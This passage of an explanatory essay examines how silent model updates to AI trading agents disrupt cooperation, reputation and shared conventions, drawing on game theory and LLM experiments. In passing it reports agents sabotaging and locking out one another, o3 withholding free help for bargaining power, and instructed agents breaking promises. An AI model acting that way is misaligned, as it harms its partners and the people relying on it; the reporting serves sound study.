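Li and Shirado mainly studied whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate less, comparing models with and without this ability in four families. In their public goods game, each of four players either keeps some money or puts it into a pot, which doubles and is then split equally. A player who puts in 100 gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping the money pays better whatever the others do, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

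| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone, varying how it reasoned. It contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33% when it first worked through fifteen steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 57.7%. A deployer can easily make changes like these without switching models.

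Groups that mixed GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, did worse as the share of o1 agents grew. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on, o1 cooperated somewhat more, and the group ended below 50% cooperation. Within mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, so a company that only compared its agent's earnings with its partners' might have considered the upgrade a success.

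*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) also found that reasoning models contribute less in public goods games. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and Affonso's results suggest that the effect does not hold generally. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. More reasoning therefore does not necessarily make an agent more selfish, and a change in the default reasoning effort, like Anthropic's in Claude Code in March 2026, may not noticeably change how a Claude agent treats its partners.

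### Help that costs nothing

Agents that work together can often help each other with almost no effort, for example by passing on a missing number. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this kind of help. Ten agents running the same model had to complete tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Passing on a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

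The eight models tested reached between 5.8% and 78.9% of what a simple program achieved by always asking, always sharing and submitting each task immediately. Their results had almost no correlation with general capability, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50.4%.

One pair in the test, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, comes from the same line of models and also appears in Affonso's study. GPT-5 Mini completed 38.6% of the possible work, up from 5.8% for GPT-4.1 Mini, because it was far better at asking for what it needed and at submitting finished tasks. But it answered only 45.4% of the requests it received, down from 77.0%. This fall in helpfulness agrees with Affonso's result. After such an upgrade, the agent's owner would have seen output rise more than sixfold, while its partners would have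 had more of their requests go unanswered.

Yadav and colleagues tried to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability by automating one half of the exchange at a time. When software granted every request, o3 reached 94.9% of the maximum. When software made all the requests and o3 only had to respond, it reached 15.2%. They conclude that o3 could do the work and was withholding information. Its private notes support this. In 39.3% of them, o3 mentioned withholding, bargaining power or putting its own tasks first, often in the language of trade, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never mentioned these in their notes.

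The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as uncooperative. It answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary version of the test. Its output fell from 50.4% to 17.2% only when software began making requests on every agent's behalf, so the large number of messages may have confused it.

Small changes in the set-up greatly affected some models' results. Paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task nearly tripled o3's output, and spelling out the steps to follow doubled GPT-5 Mini's. The same changes hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already close to its limit. A deployer who adds a bonus or a rule to make one model helpful might later find that it has little effect on the next model.

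### Shared code and conflicting orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares the company's own models in longer and less scripted work. Researchers gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. All the agents in a group ran the same model, and the researchers ran the exercise with five models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

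The study measured how many proposed changes were merged into the main version of the code, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. In separate groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but they worked on the same files, and most of their changes conflicted with others or were abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared a relatively large amount of code and still merged most of their work.

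The games were all bad, whichever model the agents used, but the change in working style would still matter to a partner. An agent built on Opus 4.6 would edit its partner's files and cause conflicts, while after an upgrade to Opus 4.8 it would mostly leave those files alone. Either habit might suit a particular partner, but a division of labour arranged around one could fit the other badly. The researchers also tried assigning roles and appointing a chief executive, but neither made much difference.

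In another experiment, agents came into conflict by accident. Anthropic told three agents running the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

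In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended when one agent shut the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and the agents often asked a human to decide. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. More capable models were not always gentler in reaching a truce, since Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace.

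The models also differed in whom they believed. In one test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. In the parts trade, a supplier's agent on an older model might accept an inflated forecast that its successor would question. A more suspicious model may also doubt an honest buyer's forecasts, but this test did not measure that.

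Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model, so the results show what happens when all the agents change version together, but not how well Opus 4.6 would cooperate with a partner that had already moved to Opus 4.8.

### Prices

A model's cooperation in games is a poor predictor of how hard it bargains. In Affonso's bargaining games, the cheaper models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total when they played each other, and the more cooperative ones did not demand less. A buyer could therefore see an agent become more cooperative after an update without getting better prices.

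Project Deal, an office marketplace from December 2025, measured the difference between two models in money. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once with the same 69 people and the same goods. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two copies. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Nobody knew which model they had. In the copy where the deals were real, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the people they represented.

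For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial because the mean price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

The owners hardly noticed the difference between models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. These people saw their results from all four markets side by side, whereas a buyer whose supplier changes models sees only one price at a time.

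Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are different sizes from one generation, so the comparison is closest to a supplier switching to a cheaper model or a router sending some negotiations to a weaker one. Instructions made less difference than the model did. Agents whose owners had asked for hard bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. If this holds elsewhere, a deployer could not rely on an unchanged system prompt to keep its agent bargaining the same way after the model changes.

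### A partner that changes partway through

In each of these experiments, a model either kept the same partners throughout or met them only once. Affonso's models began every trial with no history, whereas an updated agent starts with its predecessor's. He never replaced a GPT-5.3 that had been defecting with GPT-5.4 partway through a trial, or had an opponent keep playing without knowing that its partner had been replaced.

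*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports the closest experiment, which changed partners openly. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Most of the models made no such adjustment. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners, at 50% against 28%. The largest drop for any model was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%. If models respond this weakly to open changes of partner, they may respond even less to an unannounced one. But they would also have no reason to cooperate less beforehand, and only an experiment that replaces one version with another during a game could show how long they take to detect the change.

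## How an unannounced change breaks reciprocity and reputation

Until someone runs that experiment, game theory is the best guide to how a silent update affects a working relationship. Since the 1980s, economists have studied partners who change without notice, though they had firms and managers in mind. Experiments with language models add some direct evidence about feuds and last rounds, but none of those described below changes a model mid-game.

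### When cooperation survives the risk of replacement

Suppose the buyer's and the supplier's agents both play grim trigger, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. In each round, someone may replace the supplier's model with one that always defects. The buyer knows the probability of this, but learns of a replacement only when the supplier's agent first defects. Few real updates would produce an agent that always defects, so this is close to a worst case.

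| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Payoff for defecting while the other cooperates | 5 |
| R | Payoff to each when both cooperate | 3 |
| P | Payoff to each when both defect | 1 |
| S | Payoff for cooperating while the other defects | 0 |
| δ | What a point in the next round is worth now | Between 0 and 1 |
| λ | Chance per round that a constant defector replaces the partner | Between 0 and 1 |

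The discount factor δ also covers the chance that the trade ends for unrelated reasons. A value of 0.9 could mean that each order has a one in ten chance of being the last.

If the buyer defects now, it gets T in this round and P in every later one. The later rounds are worth δP + δ²P + δ³P and so on, which adds up to δP/(1−δ), so defecting is worth T + δP/(1−δ). A later replacement doesn't change this sum, because the old model would punish the buyer and the new one would defect anyway.

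Call the value of cooperating V. The buyer gets R now. With probability 1−λ the same partner is there next round, and the buyer's position is again worth V. With probability λ it meets the defector, gets S once, and then defects and gets P from then on. So V = R + δ(1−λ)V + δλ(S + δP/(1−δ)), and solving for V gives:

V = [R + δλ(S + δP/(1−δ))] / [1 − δ(1−λ)]

Cooperation pays as long as V is at least T + δP/(1−δ). Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a limit on the replacement risk:

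λ ≤ [R − (1−δ)T − δP] / [δ(T − S)]

With the payoffs in the table, the limit is about 0.36 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.13 when δ is 0.6. It never exceeds 0.4, however patient the agents are. If δ is below 0.5, cooperation fails even with no risk of replacement.

Real updates are much rarer than this. A buyer that orders weekly from a supplier whose model changes once a year faces a λ of about 0.02. At a δ of 0.9, cooperating is then worth 26.8 points and defecting 14. `deepseek-chat` changed ten times in 101 weeks. If every release were a constant defector, a weekly buyer would face a λ of only about 0.1. If one release in five were a constant defector, λ would again be 0.02.

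So the risk of an update is seldom a good reason to stop cooperating. Most relationships will still be cooperative when the model changes, and most of the damage depends on what the two agents do next.

### How one bad round becomes a feud

A constant defector does limited harm to a grim trigger player, who loses one round and then stops cooperating. The sadder case is a new model that would have cooperated but looks as if it hasn't. Suppose the supplier's new model misreads "12" and ships twelve parts instead of twelve boxes. The buyer's agent sees an almost empty delivery and takes it for a defection. If both agents play tit-for-tat, the next rounds go like this:

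| Round | Buyer | Supplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but appears to defect | The new model misreads the order |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | The buyer answers the short delivery |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Each copies the other's move in round 2 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Each copies the other's move in round 3 |

The agents can alternate like this indefinitely, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may end the alternation or make things worse. If the buyer also misreads the supplier's cooperation in round 4, both defect in round 5 and then keep copying each other's defection, earning 1 point each a round. Two grim trigger players reach mutual defection by round 3 after only one mistake. The supplier's log would record an order filled as written, followed by an unprovoked defection by the buyer, so each side has grounds to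 blame the other.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports a feud of this kind. Agents built on Google's Gemma 3 12B played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma without being told its length. To simulate mistakes, the software had a 10% chance of reversing each choice. In one game without messages, two agents cooperated for five rounds, until one defected to test the other's strategy. Both then retaliated out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. The game involved no model update, but a new model's first odd move could plausibly have the same effect as that test.

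How long such a feud lasts depends on how often the agents forgive. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5% of its partners' defections and Gemini 3 Flash after 0.3%. Suppose two agents are locked in mutual defection and each independently forgives at the same fixed rate f. The chance that at least one forgives in a given round is 1 − (1−f)². At 4.5%, this chance is 8.8%, so the first forgiving move takes about 11 rounds on average. At 0.3%, it takes about 167. If the agents trade once a week, the average wait is under three months at the higher rate and more than three years at the lower one.

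One forgiving move usually doesn't end the feud, either. The other agent will probably cooperate in the next round, but by then the forgiving agent has suffered another defection and has probably gone back to defecting, which puts them in the alternating pattern from the table. If both agents also return cooperation at Opus 4.6's measured rate of 92.8%, the average wait for a round in which both cooperate is about 52 rounds. With Gemini 3 Flash's rates, it is over 10,000. These numbers illustrate how much small differences in forgiveness matter, but they aren't forecasts, because the rates are averages from short games and in a real trade someone would presumably step in long before round 52.

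Talking helps agents too. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues let their agents exchange messages, an ordinary agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22. In one game, after both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

But messages repair a relationship only if they are honest, and an update can also make them dishonest. The ordinary agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84%. An ordinary agent earned 2.33 points a round with another ordinary agent and 1.55 with a deceptive one. A buyer that has learned over many months to believe its supplier's apologies has no particular reason to stop when the supplier's model changes.

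A concession can end a feud. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity, and a larger quantity cut into the other's profit. The researchers raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, well above the cooperative level of 3.75, and the other retaliated with 5. When the researchers then cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, below the cooperative level, the other immediately returned to 3.75. A supplier could try something similar, such as offering one unusually good price, if it realised that its new model had caused offence. A supplier that does not know about the update probably won't realise this.

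Memory can make a quarrel continue after the model that started it is replaced, because the new model usually inherits its predecessor's notes. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested agents in four games, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds, and found that longer recall made them less willing to cooperate. An update can also end a quarrel if the new model is more forgiving than the old one.

### When the replacement date is known

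A supplier that announces the change prevents some misreadings, since a buyer who expects a new model may ask about a strange delivery before retaliating. However, the announcement can also create a last round with the old model.

Suppose the supplier announces that a new model will take over on 1 March. The buyer then knows which Monday is the last with the old model. If it expects the new model to ignore whatever happened before, defecting on that Monday earns 5 points instead of 3 and nobody punishes it later. The supplier's agent can reason in the same way, so neither expects the other to cooperate on the last Monday. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting on the Monday before that, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier Monday back to the day of the announcement.

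Giving a period instead of a date doesn't help. If the supplier says only that the change will come within ten weeks, there is still a last possible Monday, and the argument can start there. An open-ended warning that the model might change someday has no such endpoint. The buyer learns only to expect a λ above zero, and cooperation can usually continue despite that.

Complete unravelling requires players who reason perfectly and know that their partner does too. Game theorists have known since 1982 that a small chance of facing a partner who plays tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation through the early rounds, because other players gain by appearing to play it too. *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour among language-model agents, cites earlier work in which a few resilient cooperators held off the collapse of cooperation.

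In the ten-round games, models ranged from Gemini 3 Pro, which always defected in a known last round, to Claude Opus 4.6, which usually cooperated in it. Gemini's written reasoning often referred to trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to strategy and defection in round ten. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, by contrast, the agents gradually became less generous as fewer rounds remained. An announcement would therefore probably bring defection forward by one round with some models and by several with others.

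The last round disappears if the successor keeps the old record and acts on it. Let w be the buyer's probability that the new model will do so, cooperating if the buyer's record is clean and defecting for good if it isn't. Defecting on the last Monday gains T − R, or 2 points. If the successor punishes it, the buyer then loses R − P, also 2 points, in every later round. The buyer does better to cooperate when:

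T − R ≤ wδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

At a δ of 0.9, w has to be at least 0.11, so a patient buyer needs only a slight suspicion that the new model will hold the defection against it. At a δ of 0.6, w has to be at least 0.67, and a buyer may find it hard to be that confident about a model it has never dealt with.

The new model may not act on the old notes even if it can read them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test in which an agent commits to a policy and then faces pressure to break it. The paper calls the difference between what the agent commits to and what it does under pressure a "Say-Do gap". A successor with such a gap could recite its predecessor's agreement with the buyer and still break it in a difficult negotiation.

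Even a known switch date does not undermine every part of the relationship. Neither agent gains by misreading "12", so neither has a reason to abandon a shared convention before the switch. The supplier's company will still want the buyer's orders in April, after its model has been replaced, so it has a reason to instruct the old agent to cooperate until the end. A silent update gives the buyer no date on which to defect, which is almost the only advantage of not announcing it.

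### Reputation when nobody sees the replacement

Reciprocity depends on the history between two partners. Reputation lets strangers use that history too, as when a new customer relies on how a supplier treated others.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains the economics with a simple game. A firm chooses high or low effort. Each customer buys once, choosing a customised or a standard product without knowing the firm's effort. The customised product is worth choosing only if high effort is at least as likely as low. If the customer trusts the firm and chooses the customised product, the firm earns 2 with high effort and 3 with low effort. If the customer chooses the standard product, the firm earns 1 with low effort.

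Customers think the firm may be a type that always works hard or a "normal" type that works hard only when that is profitable. Its reputation is the probability they assign to the first type. If they start with even a small probability, a sufficiently patient normal firm can win their trust by repeatedly working hard. Among agents, the nearest thing to a type is the model together with its instructions and serving set-up, so a silent update changes an agent's type while its name stays the same.

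Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied this for firms whose only asset is a name, which owners can sell without customers seeing the sale. He found that hidden sales guarantee an active market for names, but that no equilibrium exists in which only good sellers buy good names. In such an equilibrium, customers would pay full price to anyone with a good name, so bad sellers would want to buy one too. A good name still carries some information. In a later model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), reputations rise after a success and fall after a failure, even though customers cannot see who owns the name.

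Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, makes it possible to sell an agent's reputation. It represents each agent's identity as a token that the owner can transfer, and the feedback scores stay with the identity. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, blocks all transfers so that nobody can sell a reputation to a successor that did not earn it. But the original owner could still run a different model under the same identity. A silent update involves no buyer, so there is no purchase price to discourage a bad successor.

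In the model in *Observable Reputation Trading*, a firm's reputation can survive a sale even when customers see it and are free to switch, because good new owners buy from good old owners and keep the most valuable customers. This result depends on new owners selecting themselves, and no similar selection happens when a provider points an alias at its latest release. The prospect of a sale doesn't reliably keep the old owner honest either. Filipovich (2000) analysed several economies in which sellers near the end of their careers could sell their names, and found that this did not improve trade and sometimes made it worse.

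### Why the possibility of replacement can help

So far hidden replacement has looked like bad news for reputation. But reputations also have a problem when nobody is ever replaced.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that a firm cannot forever keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its short-term interest if customers see only noisy signs of effort, such as whether a delivery was good. Once customers are nearly certain that the firm always works hard, one bad delivery barely changes their minds, so the firm can slack a little with almost no harm to its reputation. Many small lapses add up, however, until customers learn what kind of firm it is. The result depends on noise, because if customers saw effort perfectly, a single lapse would reveal the firm's type, and fear of that could keep it working hard indefinitely.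 The paper concludes that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing customers' doubts about the firm.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models firms as either competent, able to choose high or low effort, or inept, capable only of low effort. Occasionally a firm leaves, and a competent or inept newcomer takes over its name unobserved. Competent firms choose high effort to show that they are not inept.

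To see why replacement matters, suppose that high effort produces a good delivery 90% of the time and low effort 50%, and that customers expect a competent firm to work hard. If they are 99.9% sure that the firm is competent, one bad delivery lowers their confidence only to 99.5%, so the firm is barely punished. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance in each round that a newcomer has taken over, and that half of all newcomers are inept. Customers' confidence can then never exceed 97.5%, and one bad delivery lowers it from there to about 87%. Because customers always suspect that the firm may have changed, it has a reason to work hard in every round. If high effort costs the firm little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard.

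Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) proved a more general result, which Mailath and Samuelson's survey describes. In each round there is a small chance that a newcomer takes over the firm, and some newcomers always work hard. So however badly the firm has behaved, customers still see at least some minimum probability that a hard-working newcomer is running it. A patient firm can therefore always rebuild its reputation.

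With λ again as the chance of replacement and μ as the share of newcomers that are reliable, the result limits how far customers' predictions can be off, on average, about a firm that works hard:

x = −(1−δ) ln(λμ) − ln(1−λ)

Here x measures surprise as relative entropy. In the game above, a customer buys the standard product only if she thinks high effort is no more likely than low, so seeing high effort surprises her by at least ln 2. If customers observe effort directly, such surprises can occur in at most a share x/ln 2 of rounds, counting earlier rounds more heavily, and the firm earns at least 2 − 2x/ln 2. If δ is 0.99 and one newcomer in ten is reliable, this guarantee is 1.53 when the chance of replacement per round is one in a million, 1.77 when it is one in a hundred, and 1.56 when it is one in ten. The guarantee is lower when replacement is too rare because a firm with a bad record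 needs a long time to convince anyone that it has changed. It is also lower when replacement is too common, since even a good record soon goes out of date.

The same logic makes it harder to punish cheating. Suppose customers plan to stop trusting a firm for good after one lapse, as in grim trigger. Mailath and Samuelson's survey, using a model adapted from Phelan (2006), shows that this plan fails when replacement is possible and customers see effort directly. If only a reliable newcomer would work hard after a lapse, the first round of high effort convinces customers that one has arrived, and they trust the name again. A normal firm can exploit this by working hard for one round and then cheating again. In the equilibrium that does exist, trust returns gradually, and a firm that has spent a long time building its reputation is as likely to exploit it as one that has just started. For agents,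 this means that the excuse "we have changed the model since then" can be persuasive even when it is false.

These results apply only partly to agents. They assume that whoever chooses the effort also profits from the reputation. This is roughly true for a supplier that edits its own system prompt or picks its own model. It is false when the provider changes the model behind an alias, because the supplier loses the customers and the provider may never hear about it. A falling reputation still warns other buyers and pushes the supplier to pin its model or look for another provider, but it puts very little pressure on the provider that made the change. The results also assume that customers correctly estimate how often replacement happens, but a buyer that can't see its supplier's change log has to guess.

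### Trust scores that pass to the next version

A trust score is a numerical measure of reputation, and it can decide how much an agent may do on its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a system of graduated authority in which agents with low trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. If a high score belongs to the agent's name, a new model inherits the freedom the old model earned and works with little oversight while people still know little about how it behaves.

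*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) divides reputation into its level, meaning how good the ratings are, and its maturity, meaning how much evidence is behind them. Both attract business. In the paper's model, an agent can cheat once, take a fraction of the value customers have entrusted to it, and start again from a worse position. A better reputation increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal. The paper is about deliberate cheating, but a silent update can expose customers to similar losses without anyone intending it, since the new model inherits the level and maturity of the old one's reputation.

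A long review history is normally a good reason to trust an agent's score, but it also slows the score's response to an update, so the new model can disappoint more customers before the score reveals the change. If an agent has 1,000 reviews averaging 96 out of 100 and every review after an update gives it 60, it takes 201 new reviews to pull the average below 90. An agent with the same average from only 20 reviews would fall below 90 after five.

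ERC-8004 would allow separate ratings for each model version, which would be better than a plain average. Each piece of feedback requires only a score from 0 to 100, but it can also carry two free-form tags. A client could use one of them for the model version, and the registry's summary function could then filter by that tag. The standard doesn't require clients to tag the version, though, and they can't do so if they don't know it.

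Some indirect evidence suggests that old scores are a poor guide to new versions. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared the results of open-source chat models across eight changes of release on trust benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as safety. It advises against assuming that a score carries over to a later generation without retesting, and recommends a fresh audit after any change to the weights, the chat template or the training recipe. These are benchmark scores, and customer ratings might carry over better or worse.

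*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes a trust layer for agent networks in which a version change cancels all earlier evidence and the agent must prove itself again. Evidence would also expire after a set time, such as thirty days. The expiry matters because the first rule works only if someone reports the new version or detects it from the agent's behaviour, and nobody reports a silent update.

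Cancelling an agent's whole record after an update also gives suppliers a strong motive to keep quiet. A supplier with a long and excellent record would lose the most by admitting to an update, even a harmless one. The replacement models suggest a milder rule. Let q be the chance that the new version behaves like the old one. Customers should give the old evidence a weight of q and give the remaining weight to what they would expect of a stranger. Suppose they were 95% confident in the old version, would be 50% confident in a stranger, and put q at 0.8. After a disclosed update, their confidence should be 86%, a drop of 9 percentage points, compared with 45 under a full reset.

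## Relying on habits compared with relying on explicit protocols

Reciprocity and reputation concern whether a partner will behave well. Over months of weekly orders, the buyer's agent has also learned how to interpret its supplier's messages, such as which phrase means that a price won't move, and what it means when no reply comes. These habits aren't written down, and they can fail when the supplier's agent switches to a new model, even if it still treats the buyer exactly as well as before.

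### How habits turn into dependencies

Four invented examples show how ordinary these regularities can be:

| What the old model did | What the buyer's agent inferred | What a new model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote "the best I can do" only at its lowest price | The price is final | Use the phrase in every offer, to be polite |
| Gave the quantity first, then the unit price | The first number is a quantity | Give the price first |
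| Rounded opening prices to the nearest $50, but not later ones | A round price leaves room to bargain | Round every price |
| Objected to a delivery date within the hour, or not at all | Silence means consent | Check the stock first and object the next morning |

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of shared habits in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to call back while the other waited, because if both called, neither got through. It didn't matter who called, and residents settled on having the original caller do it.

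Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that almost everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do, although a different regularity would have worked too. These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know, and so on.

Reading "12" as twelve boxes fits this definition. Each agent expects the other to mean boxes, mostly because of precedent. After a silent update to the supplier's agent, the buyer's agent still has the precedent, but the supplier's new model did not take part in it. If the new model reads its predecessor's notes, it may carry on as before. Otherwise it will probably read "12" in the way its training makes most natural. The damage is easier to repair than a feud, because the supplier's agent has good reason to return to boxes once somebody points out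 the problem.

The phrase "the best I can do" doesn't meet Lewis's definition, because the supplier's agent never expected the buyer to draw a conclusion from it. Only the buyer relies on the habit. Software engineers call this one-sided reliance Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody who depends on it, regardless of what the developers promise in the documentation.

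Language models have more observable behaviour for other agents to depend on than conventional software does, including tone, length and choice of words. This dependence is also harder to find. A programmer who depends on an undocumented behaviour usually writes that dependence into code, where a colleague can see it. An agent may store it in memory or relearn it each week from the order history, and its owner may never find out. Regression tests before an update can protect only the habits that somebody knows about.

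### A polite phrase that misleads the buyer

Suppose the supplier's agent will sell the weekly order for as little as $1,000. The old model usually opened at $1,150, came down in two or three steps and finished with "$1,040 is the best I can do". It never changed its price after that. The buyer's agent therefore saved a note to stop bargaining when it sees this phrase, and either accept or buy elsewhere.

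The new model has the same lowest price and would make the same concessions, but its tone is a little warmer. It opens with "Thanks for your order! The best I can do this week is $1,150." The buyer's agent reads its note and stops bargaining.

If the buyer can pay up to $1,200, its agent accepts, and the order costs $110 more than the week before. If the buyer's limit is $1,100, the agent leaves, and both companies lose a sale that would have suited them at any price between $1,000 and $1,100.

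Neither company's log contains an error. The buyer sees a price rise, and the supplier sees a customer who has stopped haggling or ordering. A pre-release test of the new model would probably have shown an improvement, with the same prices and a friendlier manner.

If the new model instead stopped using the phrase, the buyer's agent would keep bargaining over a price that was already final, and the supplier's agent might eventually end the talks.

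### What a shared history is worth

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, measured some elements of this example in 720 negotiation games. Two agents drew on the same limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before placing its order. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing for that round.

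The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini or Qwen 3.5 Flash, which differed in habits that a partner could learn to rely on. When one agent told the other exactly what to take, Sonnet went along with 44% of the proposals, Qwen with 32% and GPT-5 Mini with 21%. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen often placed their orders before they had used all their messages, while Sonnet more often talked until the limit. A partner used to Sonnet might save an important point for its last message and find that GPT-5 Mini had already ordered. These differences between models are only indirect evidence about the effects of updates.

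Yao and colleagues also compared steady partners with changing ones. In the changing condition, one agent lost its memory after every round, while the other kept its memory and was told in its instructions that it faced a different opponent each time. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which two agents on the same model reached the best joint result, first with a steady partner and then with changing ones.

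| Model | Strong conflict | Mild conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 43 and 35 | 69 and 64 | 90 and 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 and 30 | 48 and 59 | 81 and 78 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 40 and 25 | 54 and 34 | 38 and 50 |

Under strong conflict, the two agents together could earn only about half the total they would have earned if each had the supply to itself. With no conflict, both could get everything they wanted.

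Changing partners lowered the average rate across the three levels by 6.3 points for GPT-5 Mini and 7.7 for Qwen, and raised it by about 4 for Sonnet. Each average comes from only 240 rounds per condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Qwen's drops of 15 and 20 points under conflict are more convincing.

Qwen agents did better with changing partners when there was no conflict, because a shared history can also preserve a bad habit. Once agents that kept the same partner had found a safe but mediocre division, they repeated it in 31 of 51 cases. Agents with changing partners had to negotiate again with each new one, and they repeated such a division in 5 of 24 cases.

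This condition is almost the reverse of a silent update, because the experimenters announced a new partner and erased its memory but kept the same model. So the study gives some idea of how much a shared history helps a pair of agents, but it can't show what happens when one of them wrongly believes it still has the same partner.

An update that makes two partners less alike may help them. Under strong conflict, a Sonnet and a GPT-5 Mini achieved 79.8% of the maximum joint reward, compared with 68.2% for two GPT-5 Minis and 63.7% for two Sonnets.

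### How a few agents can overturn a convention

Conventions also form among larger groups of agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. The agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations came to use the same name. Some names became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents started with no preference between them.

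The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Once this committed minority was large enough, the other agents switched to the name it used. The size it needed depended on the model and on the convention it was trying to replace.

An updated agent could unintentionally act as a committed member of this kind. If a new model reads "12" as single parts and ignores its partners' corrections, they may find it easier to adapt to the new reading. If it responds to corrections, the old convention will probably survive. The experiment used agents designed to be stubborn, so it tested only the first possibility. It also did not replace any models.

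### Replacing one member of a team

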